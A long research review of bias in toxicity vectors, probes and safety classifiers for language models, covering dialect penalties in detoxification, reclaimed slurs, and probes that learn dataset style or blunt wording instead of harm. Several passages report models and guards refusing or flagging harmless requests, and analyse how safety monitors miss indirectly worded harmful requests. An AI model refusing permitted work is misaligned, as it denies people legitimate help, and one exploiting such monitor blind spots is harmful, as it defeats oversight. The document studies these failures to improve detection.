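Xu and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity. For a text of n tokens, this is

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

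A perplexity of 50 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. A sharp rise in perplexity on harmless text means the model has become worse at predicting how some people write.

The researchers compared dialects using AAE tweets paired with white-aligned versions of the same content, which largely removes the problem with Ghimire's averages. But they used Perspective to select the non-toxic pairs, so the test may have excluded some of the harmless AAE that toxicity classifiers misjudge most badly.

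Perplexity rose on all the harmless tweets, but it rose more on those in AAE and those that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap between AAE and white-aligned tweets. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets before detoxification, and the ratio grew to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength. At that point, a typical AAE token got about one four-hundredth the probability of a typical white-aligned token. But GeDi can distort probabilities severely, so the ratio of 400 is a poor guide to how readable the text was. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used one hundredth of that strength for their main comparison.

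Human ratings are a better guide. The researchers prompted the models with the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets and generated 30 more tokens for each. For each prompt, three crowd workers compared a continuation from the original GPT-2 with one from a detoxified version and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which stayed closer to the topic and which better matched the prompt's style.

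According to these workers, all four methods reduced toxicity but made the text worse in other ways. On every measure of quality, the detoxified models did worse with AAE prompts than with white-aligned ones. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where workers preferred GeDi only half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned ones. One AAE prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Workers unfamiliar with AAE may have misjudged fluency and style, but their errors would tend to favor continuations in standard English, so the real loss could be larger.

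Xu and colleagues blame the labels. Crowd workers misjudge AAE, and many toxic comments target minorities, so both AAE and mentions of minorities become associated with the toxic label. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. Alternatively, because GPT-2 already predicted AAE badly, any disturbance of the model might reduce its performance on AAE the most. The results for tweets that mention minorities are some evidence against this alternative, since the model also got worse on those tweets, which weren't necessarily in AAE.

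### Filtering, and the limits of perplexity

Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed high-scoring documents from a model's training data. Their unfiltered model had a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, or perplexities of about 252 and 118. Filtering raised the loss on both dialects, but more on AAE. AAE made up only 0.07% of the documents in the training collection, and the strictest filter kept only 22% of all documents, so some of the damage may have come from having even fewer examples of AAE.

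They also prompted the models with tweets in each dialect and scored the continuations for toxicity. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective, and the average toxicity that human annotators found in 100 samples per setting.

| | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model, Perspective | 72% | 59% |
| Strictest filter, Perspective | 22% | 14% |
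| Unfiltered model, annotators | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter, annotators | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to continuations of AAE prompts both before and after filtering, but the annotators found hardly any difference. Their average ratings had standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could have missed a modest real difference. Even so, the ratings do not support the gap in Perspective's scores.

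Serious bias can also leave perplexity almost unchanged. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than −(ln ε)/n. Suppose a filter accepts 1% of AAE texts and all other texts. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.046 per token, so perplexity rises by less than 5%, even though users would almost never see AAE from this model. A small perplexity gap therefore isn't evidence that a dialect is safe, though large gaps like those that Xu and colleagues found are evidence of harm.

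### Toxicity vectors since 2025

Researchers still build toxicity vectors from the same labels, but no vector from 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published test on AAE. *ConVAWG* (2026), a framework for generating synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, computes its toxicity vector as a difference of means on Civil Comments. The researchers chose steering strengths using Detoxify scores on RealToxicityPrompts, with further checks on perplexity and diversity. They add the vector to make the dialogue more toxic, so if the vector has a dialect component, it could also make the abusers sound more like speakers of AAE.

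*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) uses a different check. It steers GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders and tests whether Gemma retains knowledge of toxic concepts after steering. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), a study of rewriting toxic text, warns that its results are not a complete assessment of harm across dialects.

The 2021 results may not carry over to these methods. GPT-2 was a weak model, and a vector at a carefully chosen strength may be much gentler than GeDi. A direction can pick up dialect only if the hidden states contain it in a suitable form. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to recognize AAE tweets from the final hidden states of many models. The classifiers scored above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, for several model families, but no better than chance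 for OpenAI's embedding models. For many other models, the training did not converge.

If no linear classifier can tell the two dialects apart better than chance at that layer, their average hidden states are the same, according to the proof behind LEACE, so dialect by itself adds nothing to a difference of means. Swearing could still affect the direction, and Harris and colleagues' results suggest that this would be enough to penalize many AAE speakers.

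### When dialect is the target concept

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the researchers wanted a dialect direction to counteract models' preference for standard English. They tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Given the beginning of a tweet in African American English (AAE), every model predicted a standard-English continuation more easily than the AAE one. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

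The preference was strongest for certain grammatical constructions, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The toxicity classifiers that Harris and colleagues tested, by contrast, reacted mainly to swear words. A model can therefore be biased against AAE in two separate ways, and fixing one won't necessarily fix the other.

The researchers computed the direction from 7,000 pairs of tweets and standard-English translations. To choose where to apply it, they added noise to the AAE words in an input and then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. They steered the four layers whose restoration moved the model most toward AAE:

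h′ = h + βm u

Here u is the dialect direction scaled to length 1, β is the overall strength, and m is larger for layers with a larger effect. Subtracting a toxicity vector that contains a dialect term would push the model the opposite way.

When the models had to choose between two continuations of an AAE text, steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. For standard-English texts, the share of matching choices changed by less than 3 points. Three native speakers on the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered version 10% of the time. They flagged 5% of the steered continuations and 35% of the unsteered ones as exaggerated.

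This direction depends on its labels too. The AAE examples were tweets written by people, but the standard-English versions were written by a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the two groups therefore includes any difference between casual human writing and machine translation. Machine-written text may also be easier for language models to predict, which could exaggerate their preference for standard English. The native speakers' ratings are good evidence that the direction captures much of what they recognize as AAE, though some of its effect could come from making the text more like a tweet. The researchers also translated the standard-English versions back into AAE. If the direction were computed from those back-translations, both groups would be machine-written, which would help separate the effect of dialect from the effect of sounding like a tweet.

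### When dialect stands in for race

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use dialect as a proxy for race in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, which *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* explicitly declines to do. To test whether models' decisions depend on race, they computed a "race" vector, steered with it, and measured how the decisions changed.

The vector came from two sets of texts in AAE and white mainstream English. One set contained tweets with human translations, and the other contained machine-translated instructions from *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias in reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. The method weights each text by how strongly the model's outputs associate it with one race or the other. The model therefore helps label the texts, which makes some sense in an audit of its own associations.

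In one test, a model decided whether to convict a defendant based on a single quoted statement. Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with the simpler method of describing the speaker as Black or white. The table gives the change in the conviction rate in percentage points, measured for steering per unit of movement toward the "Black" end of the vector.

| Model | Steering with the dialect-based vector | Stating the speaker's race |
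|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | −14.4 |
| Ministral-8B | +6.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.3 | −6.4 |
| Saul-7B, a legal model | +19.7 | −14.7 |

The two tests gave opposite results for all four models. Cyberey and colleagues consider steering the more reliable test, partly because a second vector gave results in the same direction for convictions. That vector came from texts that people had written either as themselves or in the voice of another race. In three of the models, its cosine similarity with the dialect-based vector was between 0.68 and 0.84. But people who imitate another race may use a stereotyped version of its dialect, which would itself make the vectors similar.

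Another explanation is that both tests are accurate and measure different things. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had earlier found that prejudice against AAE speakers persisted in models after training had reduced their open racial bias. A model could be lenient toward defendants described as Black and harsh toward those who speak AAE. If so, calling the vector "race" would hide the difference. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that a single line from Black to white grossly oversimplifies race.

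Using dialect as a proxy for race assumes that the two are closely linked, but the evidence for this is weak. In the survey data that Sap and colleagues used, the correlation between a tweet's estimated probability of being in AAE and its author being Black was 0.21. Many Black Americans don't write in AAE, or do so only in some settings, and some people who aren't Black use it or imitate it. The usual dialect detector also learned to identify AAE from census data on race, so researchers who use its labels to study race rely on a link between race and dialect that was built into the detector.

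Discrimination against a dialect is harmful whatever the speaker's race, so testing for it can be justified without appealing to race. But a model that passes such a test could still treat Black people unfairly when they write in standard English.

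## Reclaimed slurs: when the label depends on the speaker

Anyone who knows African American English can tell that "I saw his ass yesterday" is harmless. Knowing the language isn't always enough to tell whether a reclaimed slur is harmless. A gay man might greet an old friend with an anti-gay slur, and a stranger might shout the same words at him as abuse. Someone who sees only the words can't tell the greeting from the abuse.

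The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the word to express pride in belonging to the group and present it as an acceptable name for the group. "Queer" is the standard example. In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a general name for the group. The n-word is an example. Insular reclamation is probably harder to label, because the hostile and friendly meanings both stay in use, and which one applies depends on who is speaking to whom.

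### Identical messages, identical hidden states

A language model computes its hidden states only from its input. If two people send the same message and the input contains only that message, the hidden states are the same at every layer. The score v·h is therefore the same for any direction v. A nonlinear probe can't separate the messages either, since it would have to give two answers for one input.

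Suppose a message appears 100 times in a dataset, 80 times between friends and 20 times as abuse. A monitor that uses only the text must flag every copy or none. Flagging none is more accurate, since it gets 80 copies right, but it misses all the abuse. If a share q of the copies is abusive, the monitor's accuracy on them cannot exceed the larger of q and 1 − q. This limit does not apply to a harmless AAE sentence that a labeler misunderstood.

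Better labels still help, up to a point. Suppose people who know the speakers label all 100 copies correctly, and the toxic and non-toxic groups contain N texts each. Then 20 copies count toward the toxic average and 80 toward the other, so the message contributes

(20 − 80)h / N = −60h / N

to the difference of means. If a labeler reacted to the slur and called every copy toxic, the contribution would be +100h / N. The correct labels make the direction treat the message as friendly, but only because friends wrote most of the copies in this dataset. On a forum where strangers use the same message mainly as abuse, a monitor built on that direction would tend to miss it.

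The hidden states for the same message can differ if the input also includes the earlier conversation or a description of the speaker. This context has to come before the message, because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Even then, a direction computed from isolated comments may not respond to the context in a useful way, because none of its labeled examples paired a comment with context that changed its meaning.

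### How much the speaker matters

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much people's judgments of harm depend on who wrote a post. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs into them. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged the posts, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author didn't. They called 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

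Part of that gap comes from the definition of harm the researchers supplied. Most of its criteria, such as using a slur pejoratively, applied only to authors outside the group. The two percentages also cover slightly different sets of posts.

Often the text does show that the author belongs to the group. One template includes the phrase "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" includes the author. Both annotators saw clear signs of membership in 464 posts. Among these, they judged only 8% of the posts that Perspective flagged to be harmful, and only 4% of those that Detoxify flagged. Such percentages are bound to be low when very few posts are harmful. The researchers had also chosen the original tweets because Detoxify scored them as highly toxic, which makes Detoxify look worse than it would on ordinary posts. Still, a better classifier could avoid these mistakes by using the signs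 in the text.

Dorn and colleagues also told three language models (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral) which group each post's author belonged to and showed them four worked examples. Even so, at least 60% of the group members' posts that each model flagged were harmless. All three models are now old, and newer ones may use this information better.

### Community members disagree too

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied whether members of a community agree with one another about reclaimed slurs. They collected about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing datasets, and selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the f-word, the n-word and the b-word, which targets women. They received 21 completed annotation tasks, each from a member of a community that had reclaimed the slur.

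For each post, the annotators said what kind of reclamation it would show if the author were in the group, and whether the use was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech, answering once for an author in the group and once for an outsider. The researchers compared the last two answers with Perspective's score for "identity attack":

gap = average of |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective's score|

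| Slur | Agreement among annotators (alpha) | Gap, author in the group | Gap, author outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Chance and colleagues conclude that Perspective generally matches people better when people assume the author is an outsider, except for the b-word. Averaged over all three slurs, the gap between Perspective and people was 0.30 for authors in the group and 0.22 for outsiders. But that difference comes entirely from the n-word. The two figures for the f-word are practically equal, and without the n-word the averages would be about 0.25 and 0.26. Perspective gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40, so it rated even the friendliest use as fairly likely to be an attack.

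Some of the largest gaps between Perspective's scores and the annotators' ratings were on posts that could be understood without knowing more about the speaker. Perspective scored a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once far higher than the annotators did because it used the British slang term for cigarettes, which is also an anti-gay slur. In another of these posts, the writer called themselves the b-word and added "and I love it!"

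Annotators disagreed for several reasons. Two people read the same joke about lemonade differently because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word and regarded it as belonging to cisgender gay men, which would make that interviewee an outsider to the word despite being part of the wider LGBTQ+ community. Asking the community therefore doesn't produce a single answer, and how to turn such disagreement into labels is a separate problem.

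The study had only six to nine annotators per slur, so one person's vote moves the share by 11 to 17 percentage points. The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so the annotators probably knew far more about AI than most people in their communities. Only 21 of the 54 people who filled in the screening survey completed the task. Chance and colleagues don't claim the results generalize. They picked posts that Detoxify had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the sample is weak evidence of how common each kind of use is online.

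### Drag queens and queer slang

The same problem affects friendly insults that contain no slur. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) examined toxicity scoring and "mock impoliteness", rudeness that LGBTQ people use with one another to cope with hostility. According to Dorn and colleagues, the main finding was that the algorithm ranked tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

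As with Ghimire's averages, the two groups wrote different tweets, so the ranking alone doesn't prove bias. The ranking may be correct if toxicity means rudeness, since drag queens can be very rude when joking and white nationalists can express hateful views politely. But in that case, both scores are misleading for anyone who wants to measure harm.

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. Its dataset contains 3,405 sentences with queer slang from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. Annotators considered all of them harmless, so every sentence that a classifier flags is a false positive. A classifier used to filter Dolma, a large training collection for language models, flagged 7.81% of the sentences. A second classifier, based on HateBERT and ToxiGen, flagged 31.16%.

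The Dolma classifier was trained on Jigsaw's comments, which are also used to derive many toxicity directions. Both classifiers scored reclaimed slurs highest, but they also gave high scores to phrases such as "throw shade", which comes from drag culture and means to insult someone subtly. One author labeled most of the sentences alone, although 33 volunteers from the community checked a sample and mostly agreed about harm. The study had no matching set of equally informal sentences without queer slang, so some of the false positives may be due to informal language in general.

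*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) shows how much a few reclaimed slurs can affect a comparison between groups. The language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of a benchmark's non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark included for only some groups. When the researchers kept the wording the same and changed only the group, differences in false positives mostly shrank toward zero. This suggests that the model did not generally flag mentions of Black people, but did wrongly flag a way of speaking that some of them use.

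### Can a better prompt fix it?

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight newer systems on the 300 IYKYK posts: four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

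WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its flags were almost useless for telling the two apart. The Allen Institute for AI built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts, so Chance and Chang present the result as a test of whether such systems can replace Perspective rather than as a failure at the task they were built for.

The test's labels are also questionable. Annotators labeled reclamation assuming that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models to assume this. A model that flagged a post because an outsider might have written it was therefore scored against labels based on a different assumption. Chance and Chang also counted a post as derogatory if most annotators saw no reclamation in it, which could include posts about cigarettes. These choices probably make the systems look somewhat worse than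 they are, but they can't explain why WildGuard flagged nearly everything.

Chance and Chang then tried "steering", by which they mean changing the prompt rather than adding anything to the models' hidden states. For ShieldGemma, they added an exception for reclaimed language to the hate speech policy in its prompt. The average probability the model gave to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, this raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.45 to 0.64 for detecting reclaimed posts.

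They attribute the improvement to a general drop in scores and conclude that ShieldGemma didn't get better at telling the two uses apart. That may be slightly too harsh, since the gap between the two averages grew by 0.07. But the change also made the system more likely to miss real abuse. For Llama 3 and WildChat, more detailed prompts also changed some answers, and most of those changes were wrong.

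Steering with a fixed vector would be even less selective. Adding αv to every hidden state changes a text's score on v to

v·(h + αv) = v·h + α(v·v)

The second term is the same for every text, so the push raises or lowers all scores on that direction equally. It can't move a friendly post below a hostile one that previously scored lower.

### Inferring the speaker's group from a profile

If the missing information is about the speaker, an obvious remedy is to check the speaker's profile. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested this. Nineteen teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English. For the Italian and Spanish posts, the teams could also use the posters' short biographies.

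The biographies helped surprisingly little. Of 24 systems entered both with and without them, 15 did worse with them. The largest gain was about 0.03 in F1, and the largest loss was 0.15. The best Italian score rose from 0.898 to 0.902, while the best Spanish score fell from 0.778 to 0.738. Some teams blamed the noise added by generic biographies such as "Music lover".

The speaker may still matter. To find enough reclaimed examples, the organizers searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so the texts already contained many clues. In Italian, a single word could be enough to guess the label. Three spellings of one slur appeared 61 times in the test set, always reclaimed, while only 5 of the 456 posts with "trans" counted as reclaimed. A biography can't add much in such cases, but it might be more useful for posts whose text is ambiguous.

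Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer group membership explicitly. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to label each tweet and biography by whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or express solidarity with it. They trained one network on those labels and combined it with another for detecting reclamation. The combined system's average F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish. A simpler system scored 0.90 and 0.67, but neither difference was statistically significant.

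This method replaces one doubtful labeler with another. Nobody checked DeepSeek's guesses against what the writers would say about themselves, and the guesses did not distinguish members of a group from its supporters. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and the risk of stereotyping and misclassifying people. They used the guesses only to train the network and reported no results for individuals. A platform that used the method for moderation would have to act on a guess about each user's sexuality or race, and would probably store it.

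Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve hate speech detection because it supports surveillance. It would also misclassify gay users as outsiders if they aren't openly gay or don't mention it in their profiles, while a hostile user could pass as an insider by adding a rainbow flag. Disclosure also carries risks. One person they interviewed believed that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because the word "trans" appeared in their profile.

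Even if the speaker's group were known for certain, many cases would remain unclear. Members of a group can use a slur against one another, and Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged some posts harmful even when they assumed the writer belonged to the group. In the IYKYK study, agreement about what to report was only 0.17 to 0.20 when everyone made that assumption. Building a system that predicts people's sexuality seems hard to justify for a small and uncertain gain in accuracy.

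### What this means for toxicity directions

No published study seems to have tested how a toxicity direction in a model's hidden states scores reclaimed slurs. It is therefore an inference that such a direction inherits classifiers' errors on these words. Classifiers often flag reclaimed language as toxic, researchers use those classifiers to label their examples, and systematic labeling errors can carry over into a direction.

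*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) is a typical example of the second step. It trains its probes on a model's responses to toxic prompts from Civil Comments. A Detoxify classifier scores each response, and any response that scores 0.5 or more becomes a toxic example, even if it scored that high only because it contained a slur used in a friendly way.

The closest existing check is in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, where a steered version of Gemma could still explain why racial slurs are harmful. So steering needn't destroy knowledge about slurs, but discussing a slur is different from using it affectionately.

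This gap matters more when a model handles other people's words. Welbl and colleagues set reclaimed slurs aside on the grounds that a language model has no identity of its own. That reasoning is sound for a chatbot speaking for itself, but it doesn't cover a model that helps a user edit a post or write dialogue, or a monitor that reads what people have written.

Correcting the labels on reclaimed slurs might not fix the direction, because hostile slurs affect it too. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmful texts, 200 of them with slurs, and 9,000 harmless texts, 90 of them with reclaimed slurs. If all the labels are correct, slurs appear in 20% of the toxic group and 1% of the non-toxic group, so the difference of means has a slur term of 0.19 and a harm term of 1. If the labeler also marks the 90 reclaimed uses as toxic, the slur term rises to 0.27 and the harm term falls to 0.92. Correcting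 every label would lower the slur term from 29% of the harm term to 19%, and the direction would still give a friendly post a higher score if it contained a slur.

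## Harm that depends on context rather than words

Words other than slurs can also mislead a labeler. A labeler that reacts to alarming words will mark "How to kill a Python process" as harmful, although the question is about stopping a computer program. It will make the same mistake with counter-speech that quotes an insult to condemn it, and it will miss a polite message that pressures a child to keep a secret.

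A labeler that relies on alarming words flags harmless texts that contain them and misses harmful texts that don't, and a concept direction can inherit both errors from its labels. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 texts are harmful. An alarming word appears in 600 of the harmful texts and 450 of the harmless ones, and the labeler marks only those 1,050 texts as toxic. Harmful texts then make up 57% of the group labeled toxic and 4.5% of the rest, so the difference of means has a harm term of 0.53 and an alarming-word term of 1. If the vectors for harm and for alarming words are equally long and at right angles, a harmless text with an alarming word scores 1 and a politely worded harmful text scores 0.53. Any cutoff low enough to catch the harmful text also flags the harmless one. With correct labels, the harm term would be 1 and the alarming-word term 0.55, so the harmful text would score higher.

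### What word-based systems miss

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that both errors come from judging a message by its wording instead of by what it does. Its examples of harm include asking for secrecy, isolating someone from family and making a friendly offer of money. In one invented example, a child receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from either an unknown adult or an older sibling planning a surprise. As with reclaimed slurs, no direction can separate the two cases if the model is given only the message.

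They predict that a system that recognizes such acts would work more evenly across languages, because people ask for secrecy in every language but use different words. They didn't test this prediction, and they know of no public dataset that pairs harmful and harmless examples of grooming, coercion or scams. All three disclose that they have roles at a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behavior.

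They ran five openly available systems on HateCheck, a public collection of short sentences for testing hate speech detection, and on its versions in ten other languages. The implicit-hate sentences contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless sentences resemble hate in form and include counter-speech, friendly swearing and denials of hateful claims. The table gives the English results. Its last column shows how well each system ranked implicit hate above the harmless sentences, where 0.5 is chance.

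| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences than any other system, but it also ranked the sentences best, so a higher cutoff would reduce its false alarms while missing more hate. No cutoff would help the toxicity classifier much, since its ranking was close to chance. Individual human annotators scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. Across all eleven languages, 51 of the 55 system-language pairs did reliably worse than native speakers. PolyGuard and the two Qwen3Guard models were built to check requests to chatbots, which puts them at some disadvantage here. The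 results are still good evidence that current systems confuse hateful wording with hate. However, they don't extend to grooming or scams, and none of the five systems is a concept direction.

### When the dataset supplies the label

The most direct evidence about hidden states comes from probes for malicious requests to chatbots. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the last token. Each request was labeled by the dataset it came from, as in Zou and colleagues' work. The malicious requests came from AdvBench and similar datasets, and the benign ones from datasets such as Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests.

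They then trained probes for seven models on Alpaca and one malicious dataset and tested them on three other datasets. Accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on the two malicious datasets, but only by 4 to 21 points on the benign one, because the probes mostly classified unfamiliar requests as benign, whatever their content. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified about 94.6% of the new benign requests but only 0.4% of the malicious requests in AdvBench.

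To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first tried naive Bayes, a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Using single words or pairs of words, it scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, usually above 95%. So words alone are enough to tell the datasets apart, although the probes may have used something else.

In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious requests with harmless content but kept the sentence form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned requests was "benign", and the probes' accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points. One probe, for Llama-3.1-8B, correctly classified 99.5% of the AdvBench requests but only 20.6% of the cleaned ones. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. This recovery is weaker evidence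 than the fall, because the probes already tended to classify unfamiliar text as benign.

The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound dangerous. Other layers and other types of classifier gave similar results. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, scored 94–98% on familiar datasets.

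Three of the models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was harmful, with accuracies of 96.5–100% on two benign and two malicious datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models understand harmfulness but that the probes don't use that understanding. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it left out the cleaned requests and the XSTest questions. A model that judged requests by their most alarming words could also do well on the four ordinary datasets.

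### Correct labels can also mislead

Most AdvBench requests really are harmful, so the main problem in these experiments wasn't wrong labels. It was that every malicious example also had the style of its dataset. Suppose that the dataset's style adds a vector s to the hidden state, at right angles to the harm vector c. If all the malicious training texts have both and the benign ones have neither, the difference of means is

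v = c + s

Suppose that c has length 1, s has length 2, and the cutoff is halfway between the two training groups. The scores are then:

| Text | Score v·h | Result with a cutoff of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, from the training dataset | 5 | Flagged |
| Cleaned, in the same style | 4 | Wrongly flagged |
| Malicious, from a new dataset | 1 | Missed |
| Benign, from a new dataset | 0 | Passed |

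This reproduces the main pattern in Wang and colleagues' results, even though v contains the whole harm vector. Every new malicious text scores above every new benign one, but the malicious texts all score below the cutoff, so accuracy on them is zero. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe learned nothing about harm.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured probes by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. Fomin combined 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary requests and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same datasets. Across four models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points. The probes therefore still worked fairly well on new datasets, though some of this ability may come from vocabulary that many attack datasets share.

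A separate classifier could identify which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time, using the text's hidden state. Fomin also found that 28–44% of the most influential sparse-autoencoder features depended on particular datasets, since their weight shrank or changed sign when one dataset was missing. But David and Fomin (2026) point out in *Prompted to Discriminate* that these features don't seem to cause the gap, so removing them wouldn't necessarily close it.

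### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might only predict refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the instruction.

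The informative cases were the models' mistakes, when they refused harmless requests or accepted harmful ones. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states for refused harmless requests tended to lie closer to those for other harmless requests, and the hidden states for accepted harmful requests closer to those for other harmful requests. Later, at the end of the prompt, the hidden states were grouped by whether the model refused.

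Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each point and added it to the hidden states of harmless requests. Both directions made the models refuse. To tell them apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and had the models answer "Certainly" or "No". The harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

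This is strong evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harm itself, because the model's answer to the question could also depend on alarming words. *HARC* (2026), a later method that couples the two directions, computes both from 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Both directions could therefore partly reflect style, as with Zou and colleagues' AdvBench and ShareGPT examples.

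*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested whether the harmfulness score depends on wording, using three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. In Gemma-4-31B, the score rose as the wording became blunter. Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues based on the same idea, flagged 44% of the indirect versions and 87% of the blunt ones. It still ranked the indirect versions above ordinary requests fairly well (AUROC 0.83), so it didn't depend on bluntness alone.

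Karne also tested whether bluntness could cause Qwen3Guard to flag a request, using a direction computed only from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests. Adding this direction to the hidden states of some indirect harmful requests raised the share flagged from 26% to 96% without changing their text. A random direction of the same length had no effect. Bluntness itself therefore made the guard more likely to flag a request as harmful.

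### Is there a representation of harm behind the shortcuts?

A harmfulness direction should improve during training if the model is learning to represent harm. Maruyama and Pace tested this in an exploratory report posted on the forum LessWrong, using 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from its nearly random starting point to the finished chatbot. For each version, they computed a difference of means between harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset and ordinary ones from Alpaca.

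On test requests from the same datasets, the AUROC was about 0.9 or higher from the start of training. A nearly random model can't have learned what harm is, so differences in wording must have been enough to separate the requests. When a language model rewrote the test requests with different vocabulary but the same meaning, the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 early in training and recovered later. The trend was clearest for the cleaned requests from Wang and colleagues, where the AUROC for separating them from the malicious originals started near chance and generally rose with training.

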